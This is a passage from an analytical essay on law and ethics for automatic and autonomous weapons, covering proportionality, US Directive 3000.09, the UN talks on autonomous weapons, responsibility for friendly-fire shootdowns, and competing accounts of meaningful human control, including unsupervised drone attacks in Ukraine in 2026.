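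Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol doesn't say how to weigh one against the other, and with an automatic weapon it is also unclear what counts as one attack. Suppose a gun in automatic mode fires twenty bursts during a raid. Nineteen cross empty sea. The twentieth, fired at a drone that threatens two or three sailors, goes towards a ferry and can be expected to kill ten passengers. Ten deaths may not look excessive for defeating a raid that could sink a ship with 300 people aboard, but they do for stopping one drone. The Protocol doesn't say which comparison to make, and a commander who considers only the raid as a whole can overlook the danger to the ferry.

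Under the precautions in Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. With a manual weapon, one officer can do all of this just before firing. In automatic mode, the crew does most of the verifying and choosing when it writes the engagement rules, and the supervisor can only cancel the attack.

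"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the law does not expect a supervisor to cancel an engagement in half a second. That doesn't excuse the captain, because knowing that nobody will have time to cancel gives the captain more reason to block certain directions of fire or keep the mode on for a shorter time.

The Protocol's articles on attacks mostly protect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions", so the protection of merchant ships and airliners over water depends more on customary law and military manuals. The articles also concern attacks on an adversary, so they give little protection to friendly forces. Iran Air 655 was a civilian airliner, but the Tornado, the F/A-18s and USS Iwo Jima belonged to friendly forces, and safety regulations and military discipline govern most accidents of that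 kind.

### What a commander has to foresee

The proportionality rule covers harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, so a commander must foresee the kinds of results that the weapon's settings allow, but doesn't have to predict each shot.

A captain who approves rules that let the system choose between a missile and a gun has to be satisfied with both, in every direction they can fire. The missile's minimum range is known, so the captain can foresee that the system will switch to the gun when a drone gets close, as USS Thomas Hudner's reportedly did in 2025.

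The captain knows that some rounds in any burst of gunfire will miss, but may not know who will be underneath them. Debris from an interception is harder to predict, though some is nearly certain. This seldom makes the interception unlawful, because the missile would usually do more damage if it landed.

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. American military lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom a Nuremberg tribunal partly acquitted in 1948. What is foreseeable therefore differs from person to person. Army testers knew before 2003 that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the second lieutenant who engaged the Tornado had not been taught this.

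Article 36 of the Protocol applies at the earlier stage and requires states to check whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States does such reviews under its own policy and is now speeding some of them up. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. His memo doesn't change the rules for using the weapons. He also told officials to treat delay in approving requests as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. Ten days may be plenty of time to review a jammer with a full set of test results, but reviewers of a gun with an automatic mode would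 need evidence of how it behaves around friendly and civilian aircraft, which the deadline doesn't provide.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Above all, it requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates.

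The policy also doesn't require a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the 2012 text, says the phrase never appeared in department policy. Officials do use it in public. One told Bloomberg in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That statement can't be true of a Phalanx in automatic mode, unless the official meant the decision to switch it on or didn't count the gun as AI. The same article reports that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, which puts the person on the loop.

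The directive is more specific about outcomes that exceed the operator's intent. It says weapons should complete an engagement within a time, an area and other operational limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Of these limits, the 2012 version mentioned only time.

Under the directive, testing, training and doctrine should give "sufficient confidence" that a system will meet this duty, which makes the duty a design standard rather than a guarantee for each shot. The software can check an engagement only against limits that someone has entered. The directive doesn't mention the choice of weapon, so an officer who ordered a missile and got gunfire would have to argue that the order was one of the "operational constraints".

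The directive also says the controls should clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Such controls could have helped the Patriot's tactical director in April 2003.

New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An exemption for ship and base defences covers operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people, in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. It applies when the defended ship, vehicle or base has people on it, and a separate clause extends it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Phalanx and Aegis fit this description well when they fire at missiles, but less well when an automatic rule also covers crewed aircraft, because the exemption doesn't specify whether an aircraft with a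 pilot inside is a materiel target.

The exemption removes only the senior review. The requirements on human judgment, testing and controls still apply, and officials must document why a weapon qualifies. These weapons have been in service for decades and protect crews who would otherwise die, which is a reason to treat them more lightly. But the mistaken shootdowns involved this class of weapon, and a review of how Patriot's criteria would work among thousands of friendly flights might have been useful before 2003.

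Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the department to make its reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers, and notes that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's auditors of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Not all ten projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey shows that the department did not follow a memo closely, not that it breached Directive 3000.09.

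The directive may already be out of date. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The January 2023 text is the latest publicly known version.

### Britain and China

In a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the paper, that involvement can consist of limits that people set beforehand. Its example is a warship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where live supervision could slow the defence too much. The British position is similar to the American one, except that the American exemption assumes an operator supervises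 the weapon, while the British paper accepts that useful supervision may not be possible for some defences.

China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The features it listed for such weapons include no human intervention at any point in their operation and no way to stop them once they have started. If a weapon must have every listed feature to be unacceptable, one with an off switch would escape the ban even if the operator had too little time to use it.

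### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC set out its position in May 2021. It wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. It repeated both demands in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). For all other autonomous weapons it proposes a combination of limits:

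- on the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates
- on the situation, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- on the working relationship between person and machine, so that a human can supervise effectively, intervene in time and switch the weapon off

These limits are largely modelled on existing missile defences rather than meant to restrict them. The ICRC accepts that armed forces mostly use such weapons against objects, in confined areas and under supervision. A Phalanx that fires only at missiles, on the open sea and during a raid, would meet the limits on target, place and duration.

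Iron Dome defends towns, so a strict rule against operating near civilians would stop it from protecting them. The ICRC offers that limit as one example among several, which leaves room for an exception. A rule that lets Aegis fire automatically at aircraft raises a different problem, because the target is an object but the shot will kill whoever is flying it.

The proposal does not define timely intervention in seconds. If the supervisor must have a chance to stop each wrong engagement, a last-ditch gun will often fail the requirement, since the earlier calculation left only two seconds for a decision against a supersonic missile, even at longer range. If the supervisor only needs to be able to switch the gun off before the next engagement, most existing systems meet the requirement. Which reading is right depends on what meaningful human control requires.

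### The talks in Geneva

States have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised as talks went on, according to a United Nations transcript. Delegations disagreed about human control. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, records complaints early in 2026 that previously agreed language on predictability and reliability was no longer in the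 text. One delegation wanted to ban any system that did not allow meaningful human control or an alternative standard, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The experts' last session was due to run from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that they reached consensus on the elements before the November conference but left the elements' legal status open. The article describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. A gun in automatic mode fits that description, because a supervisor who only watches has not intervened. A future instrument could still permit such a gun under conditions.

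The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that the mandate uses a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations objected to that word. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are fair, since the parties have moved from discussing elements to drafting an instrument but have not committed to making it binding.

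Accounts differ somewhat on which countries obstructed a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian, mostly blames Russia and says American diplomats sought a compromise. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, though it also says that European and NATO states, and China, supported a new protocol or were open to one.

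In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. A majority of states could adopt a treaty outside the convention, as governments did in 2008 when they banned cluster munitions. Such a treaty wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined it, and their weapons are among those it would most need to cover.

### Who answers for an outcome nobody intended?

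Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that the programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes attack the wrong target, that the commander didn't choose the target and couldn't predict it, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone be responsible for each death.

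His argument applies best to a weapon that learns and acts in ways its makers can't foresee. Phalanx and Aegis follow rules that identifiable people wrote, approved and activated. When one of these systems fires at the wrong target, investigators can usually ask who approved the rule and what that person knew. Responsibility becomes harder to assign as the commander's decision gets further from the attack. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to strike a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks and breaks the law, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

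A simple defense of existing law is that commanders answer for their own decision to activate the weapon. A captain who used automatic mode beside a busy air corridor, knowing that airliners matched the weapon's targeting rule, could not blame the software. Defenders of existing law often point to command responsibility, under which a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about. That doctrine fits awkwardly here, because a gun is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

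Criminal law leaves most accidents unpunished. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, launching a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker acts intentionally and knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. An honest mistake usually does not meet that standard. The United States punished nobody for shooting down Iran Air 655, although a captain decided to fire. So part of the responsibility gap is older than autonomous weapons. Automation can widen the gap by spreading one decision among people who each knew only part of what went wrong.

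Operators' responsibility depends on what they knew and could do. A supervisor who saw that a gun was pointing at a friendly aircraft and did nothing could face charges under military law, but one who had only half a second to react could not reasonably be blamed. A navy can also end an officer's career without a trial, as the US Navy did when it relieved the captain of USS Gettysburg of command.

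Weapon makers are well protected from lawsuits, at least in American courts. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that the law bars suits over the military's combat activities in time of war.

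A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and under general international law a state is responsible even for the acts of officials who exceed their orders. It can't avoid responsibility by saying that the software chose the target, because its own forces switched the weapon on. Iran took the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

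The families got money eight years after the shootdown, but no court ruled on whether the attack was lawful. Victims of friendly fire mostly lack even that route to payment. Since *Feres v. United States* in 1950, American service members and their families have been unable to sue their government over injuries and deaths that arise from military service, and no foreign state can bring a claim for them when their own side fires.

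## Is a supervisor with seconds to act in meaningful control?

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute some of its success in diplomacy to "constructive ambiguity", which lets governments with very different views endorse the same words. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone has to decide whether a particular supervisor meets the standard.

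Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether an officer watching a gun in automatic mode is in control if there are about four seconds to stop a wrong shot. Much of their disagreement is about when a person has to exercise control.

### Control exercised in advance

One answer is that the captain exercised control months earlier, so the officer doesn't need more than four seconds. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, bases this position on an analogy with medicine. Patients can write an advance care directive, which tells doctors what to do if the patient can no longer decide. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons, in which people with the authority to use a weapon would decide, with expert advice and no time pressure, what it may do when events move too fast for anyone to follow.

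They would prepare by working with the weapon in trials and exercises. A simulator could slow down a fast engagement so they could examine each decision. The finished directive would work like a contract, and investigators could check the weapon's behaviour against it after an incident.

Devitt's main reason is that training can speed up a pilot's reactions but not careful deliberation, such as weighing the danger to a ferry against the danger to a warship. A rule that a captain thought about for an afternoon may therefore reflect more human judgement than a veto given in half a second. She calls setting such rules in advance command rather than control, because commanders answer for what their forces do without directing every movement. Aegis crews already do something similar when they write and test their engagement rules before a deployment.

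One objection is that nobody can foresee every situation. If a rule depends on eight features of a track, and each feature has three possible values, there are 6,561 combinations. A crew that spent a minute on each would need about 109 hours. Software can shorten the job by listing only the combinations in which the weapon would fire, but it can't include a feature that nobody thought of, such as whether a returning jet's transponder has failed without the pilot knowing.

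A doctor reading a care directive can consider what the patient would have wanted in circumstances it doesn't mention, while a gun only checks whether the conditions are met. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy law and ethics, and accepts that a contract may not fully explain unexpected emergent behaviour.

An early version of the Brimstone missile, used by Britain's Royal Air Force, could find targets only by searching inside a box that an operator had drawn on the map. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. They conclude that setting limits in advance is enough only if the box covers so small an area and so short a time that each targeting decision clearly belongs to the person who drew it.

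A defender of advance control can reply that a commander need only limit what the weapon can do and accept the remaining risk, without foreseeing every situation. This is reasonable to ask of a captain whose gun is live for ten minutes on an empty sea. It is much less reasonable in airspace full of friendly jets, where the remaining risk is large and the captain may have no good estimate of it.

### A role that is too small and too hard

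*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion. It catalogues 28 air-defence systems and looks closely at four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. The four are Aegis, Patriot, and the systems that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in Iran in 2020.

They argue that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators have little to do while the system works, but when something goes wrong they have seconds to judge a conclusion the machine reached from data they haven't examined. On this view, a supervisor who fails to stop a wrong shot was given a task that no one could be expected to do reliably.

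Bode and Watts say a person in meaningful control must:

- understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses
- understand the situation around the weapon well enough
- be able to scrutinise the machine's decision instead of over-trusting it

The supervisor must also be able to abort the attack. The Patriot's tactical director in April 2003 apparently didn't understand what his system would do next, and the crew of USS Gettysburg in 2024 didn't understand the situation around their ship. A well-trained officer with four seconds might understand both and still have no time to scrutinise anything. On this view, better training is necessary but can't fully solve this problem.

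Bode and Watts also reject the idea that control at an earlier stage can make up for its absence at the moment of use. They think the everyday use of air-defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces operate, has led governments to regard a very small human role as normal. No government had to argue for that standard in public, and it could weaken any stricter one that diplomats write.

Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that weapons using artificial intelligence leave people less and less room to act as moral agents. To do so, a person must see herself as a moral agent, know enough to foresee the likely results, and truly make the decision herself. People make routine choices quickly and automatically, and they tend to ignore doubt and missing evidence when they do. The faster the machine works, the less likely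 an operator is to switch to slower, deliberate thinking. An operator who accepts a target in a second may be legally responsible for a decision she did not truly make herself.

Part of Schwarz's argument concerns systems that learn from data, whose reasoning even their programmers may be unable to follow. That part applies less well to Phalanx or Aegis, because people wrote their rules and can read them. Her point about hurried thinking applies fully to both, because it concerns how the supervisor thinks.

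The most serious reply to Bode, Watts and Schwarz is that the alternative may be an undefended ship. In the earlier example of a supersonic missile, the crew had two seconds to decide. If the law required someone to scrutinise the system's conclusion first, the crew would in effect have to accept the hit. The lives of the sailors on board also count, and 37 sailors died on USS Stark while its gun was in stand-by.

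A second reply is that few weapons have ever met such a standard. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, criticises a definition from a group of robotics experts that required commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. He cites the objection that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. Catapult crews also had no way to abort an attack once they had released the stone.

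Both replies are good reasons to let the ship use its gun, but they don't show that the supervisor controls it. A captain may be right to turn on a weapon that nobody can stop in time. If governments called the gun "controlled" because it was necessary, they would lose a reason to look for ways to give the supervisor more time. Bode and Watts would need to say whether a treaty built on their conditions should make an exception for the last few seconds before a missile hits.

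### Control that depends on the task

Amoroso and Tamburrini do provide for such an exception. They think one standard for every weapon will be either too strict for a Phalanx or too loose for a weapon that hunts people. They rank the ways in which people and machines can share an attack, from most human control to least:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. The software suggests several targets and a person chooses one.
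3. The software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. The software selects and attacks, and a person can veto.
5. The software selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

By default, a weapon would have to stay at one of the top two levels of human control. States could then agree on exceptions, written as "bridge rules" that link a type of weapon and a setting to a level of control. One such rule would accept a human veto as enough control for a weapon used only to defend against objects in sufficiently orderly surroundings. Under this proposal, the bottom level is incompatible with meaningful human control.

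This fits the naval gun well, because an incoming missile can't surrender, has no dignity to violate and leaves little doubt about its purpose. The person remains a "fail-safe" who can step in when the machine goes wrong.

The pair accept that automation bias gets worse when a person can only override the machine, and that faster weapons could reduce supervision to an illusion. A critic could reply that for the officer with four seconds, the fail-safe may already be mostly a formality. The rule also depends on how the machine classifies targets. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had classified it as a missile, which is an object, and fired to defend itself, killing two people.

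The rule would presumably have required a higher level of control over Iraq and Kuwait, because the sky there was not orderly and thousands of friendly flights were crossing it. That might have helped, but the Patriot crew did decide to launch at the Tornado. A higher level of control helps only if the person has evidence that the machine lacks.

Cook proposes a test with three factors instead of a ladder:

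- time: how long the weapon could still strike after people lose the ability to abort or divert it
- geography: how large an area it can strike in, and who is there
- discernment: how carefully it distinguishes its targets

A weapon that does badly on one or two factors must do very well on the rest. Anti-personnel mines do badly on time, because they can stay active for decades, and on discernment, because they can't tell a soldier from a child or an animal. An air-to-air missile that chases one designated aircraft for a few minutes does well on all three.

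Cook doesn't use a close-in gun as a worked example, and the time factor is harder to apply to one than it looks. If the supervisor could really stop every burst, people would lose control only when the rounds left the barrel, a second or two before they reached the target. But Cook counts a supervised system as fully autonomous if it works too fast for a person to intervene in practice. On that reading, people lose control of the gun when they switch it to automatic mode and regain it when they switch it off. The same gun with the same supervisor would then score well if it was on automatic for ten minutes during a raid, and much worse if it was left on for a twelve-hour night.

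The table assumes that the gun spends ten minutes in automatic mode and engages targets within 1.5 km. For the position beside the city, it also assumes that the coastline runs straight past the gun.

| Factor | Gun at sea | Same gun beside a city |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Good: ten minutes | Good: ten minutes |
| Geography | Good: about 7 square kilometres of nearly empty sea | Poor: half of the same area is over homes |
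| Discernment | Medium: the gun checks only its criteria, but little else fits them | Lower: the criteria are the same, but more harmless aircraft may fit them |
| Likely result | Passes | Fails unless the crew adds limits |

Beside the city, the gun also endangers people outside the area in which it can engage a target. Phalanx rounds hit USS Missouri from two to three miles away. If stray rounds can reach 4 km and 4,000 people live in each square kilometre of the city, about 100,000 people are within range. Cook's geography factor measures where a weapon may engage its target, so a lawyer applying it would have to remember to consider where stray rounds land.

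The crew could improve the gun's score by adding a no-fire sector over the city, self-destroying shells and civilian flight data. C-RAM already uses the last two. The test is useful here because it shows which limits would make a difference, whereas the term "on the loop" describes both guns equally well.

Cook concedes that the test leaves a large grey area that governments would exploit, but replies that courts already handle vague standards such as proportionality. The time factor is a deeper problem. Under Cook's test, a short gap between losing control and striking counts in a weapon's favour, because little can change in a few seconds. Bode and Watts count the same gap against it, because nobody can think in that time. A gun at sea can therefore do well on Cook's measure, which is how far the situation can drift from what the commander knew, and badly on Bode and Watts's, which is whether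 a person can judge the shot.

### Certifying the weapon before anyone uses it

Other critics think it is a mistake to look for control in the last few seconds. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an opinion article in Technology and Society by a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, calls meaningful human control ill-defined and possibly a red herring. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act. The article argues that giving a stressed operator the final decision can add errors, because people under time pressure tend to overlook relevant information.

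Its main example did not involve an autonomous weapon. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15s, didn't know this. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

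The article proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. A senior person would certify in advance that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers would have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies targets and follows its rules better than people do in similar circumstances. Manufacturers would also lose their legal protection when a weapon fails on the battlefield. The proposal mainly concerns offensive weapons, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a defensive gun, because its supervisor has even less time.

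More time doesn't always help people, either. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a case that CNN reported in September. The American military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. People made every decision, yet aircraft were already in the air by the time someone found the error. Still, they found it before anyone boarded the ship, which is a point in favour of slow decisions.

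The weak part of the case for certification is the certificate. Technology and Society admits that nobody has solved this problem for systems that rely on machine learning, because engineers can't predict when such a system will misidentify something it hasn't seen before. A gun with written rules is easier to test, but accidents are rare enough to make even that test very long. If a weapon wrongly engages a friendly aircraft with probability $p$ on each pass, the number of passes without a mistake that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate is below $p$ is about

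$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in 20,500. To show that a new version was safer, testers would need about 61,000 passes without a mistake. If only one sortie in ten came near a battery, the rate per encounter was ten times higher, and about 6,000 passes would be enough.

A simulator can run 61,000 passes quickly, but it contains only the problems that its designers know about, and the false missile tracks of 2003 would have been hard to discover that way. Testers had discovered another fault, that the Patriot tended to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army fielded the system without correcting it. Supporters of certification can fairly say that the Army failed to act on a test result, and that a binding certificate would have forced it to act. But the certificate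 would be valid only for the conditions covered by the tests, and a supervisor is the only safeguard that might notice when conditions have changed.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), define such control by two conditions, neither of which depends on where in the sequence a person acts. Under "tracking", the whole system, including its operators, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts did. Under "tracing", it must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for those actions.

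A system that can switch from a missile to a gun illustrates the conditions. Suppose a captain orders a missile fired at a drone, but the drone is inside the missile's minimum range by the time the crew acts. The engagement rules allow the system to reassign the target to the gun, so the gun fires.

Whether this satisfies tracking depends on why the captain asked for a missile. If the captain chose it because it was the weapon most likely to hit, the reason was to stop the drone, and firing the gun was consistent with that reason. If the captain chose it because gunfire might hit a ferry behind the drone, firing the gun was consistent with stopping the drone but not with protecting the ferry. Only the second case is a failure of control, even though the order, the weapon and the shot are the same in both.

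Engineers can test for this by adding the ferry to a simulated engagement and checking whether the choice of weapon changes. If the gun fires either way, the software isn't tracking the danger to the ferry, and someone else has to. A supervisor with thirty seconds could notice the ferry and stop the gun, which would make the system as a whole responsive to the danger. A supervisor with half a second adds almost nothing, so the rule would have to protect the ferry.

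Whether the tracing condition is met depends on who knew that the weapon could change. A captain who approved the reassignment rule, practised with it and knew that the gun would take over at close range meets the condition. If a software update had introduced the rule and nobody had told the crew, neither the captain nor the programmer could reasonably answer for the result, because the captain, who could see the ferry, did not know about the rule, and the programmer who understood the rule could not know about the ferry.

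In the engagement off Israel that Naval News reported, the crew of USS Thomas Hudner presumably wanted to stop the second drone. The ship's deck gun served that purpose, so the choice of gun probably met the tracking condition. The public account doesn't include enough detail about the settings or the crew's knowledge to judge whether the tracing condition was met.

This account explains why human approval can be worthless. On USS Saratoga in 1992, people approved each step towards launching two missiles at a friendly ship, but the launch did not respond to the officers' main reason for acting, to hold a drill. The account also explains how a gun could be under control without a useful human veto, if its rules reflected all the important reasons and the captain understood them.

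Its weakness is that it lacks a way to weigh the "relevant" reasons against each other when those of the captain, the ferry passengers and the admiral conflict, as they may. The law of war settles part of this, because it forbids excessive harm to civilians whatever the captain wants. Someone has to make a moral judgement about the rest before using the conditions to decide whether control is meaningful.

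### Drones with no operator link

Two reports in 2026 described attacks in which nobody could intervene after launch. Everyone in this debate, however, assumes the gun has a supervisor, even if that person has only seconds to act.

In June, the Ukrainian drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched an area and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. Operators had no video and no way to intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards showed several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

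Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but said he was not at the attack, and nobody can independently check his account, according to Watson's *Ukraine*. No video of the attack exists. He also has a commercial interest, since Small Wars Journal reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He said the test was never repeated on a larger scale. As late as April 2026, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reported the think tank CSIS's finding that fully autonomous weapons did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, though its researchers could easily have missed a single secret test.

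The other attack killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian operators sent a small drone towards a petrol station and that it then selected its own target, most likely the propane tanks there. The wreckage contained an Nvidia minicomputer but no communication antennas. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone crashed into a wall and the debris killed the three people.

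The missing antennas are good evidence that no operator was steering the drone at the end. They are weaker evidence that the drone chose the target, because an operator could have loaded a picture of the tanks or their coordinates before launch. The investigators say further forensic work confirmed their theory, but they belong to one side in the war, and the published accounts don't describe that work.

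If the reports are accurate, does the long acceptance of defensive guns justify such attacks? The best argument that it does starts with Cook's point about speed. If a supervisor can't stop a Phalanx in time, the supervisor makes no practical difference, and a drone with no operator link is no worse than a supervised gun. A drone-maker could add that limits on where a weapon is used can replace supervision, because a stretch of front line with only soldiers in it is like the deep water where the CAPTOR mine waited for submarines.

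But a Phalanx supervisor who is too late to stop one burst can still switch the gun off before the next, whereas nobody could recall the ten quadcopters once they had begun their search. Armed forces also have different reasons for removing the person in the two cases. Cook lists three reasons for wanting full autonomy: speed, mass attacks, and places where communications fail. The first two apply to defensive guns, because the enemy decides when the missile arrives. An attacker who sends drones towards a trench or a petrol station usually chooses the time, and gives up the operator mainly because the enemy may jam the link.

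The targets also differ, because a soldier, unlike a missile, can be wounded or surrender, and the law then protects him. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to approve each attack on people for this reason, even in a desert or on the high seas, where there are no civilians. Kokhanovskyy said of his drones that "everything it sees will be killed", which would include a soldier with his hands up.

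His statement also shows the difference between Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions unusually clearly. The people who launched the drones apparently knew what would happen, so the deaths can be traced to them, but the drones did not track any reason to spare someone. In Zaporizhzhia, a drone that recognises propane tanks would likewise not respond to the presence of people near them.

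The defensive precedent therefore doesn't extend to either attack, though it fits drones that intercept other drones better. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones which, according to Small Wars Journal, needs a person only at the last step. If a mass attack arrived too fast for that person to approve each interception, the case for removing the approval step would be much like the case for Phalanx, provided the battery attacked only uncrewed aircraft and someone could switch it off.
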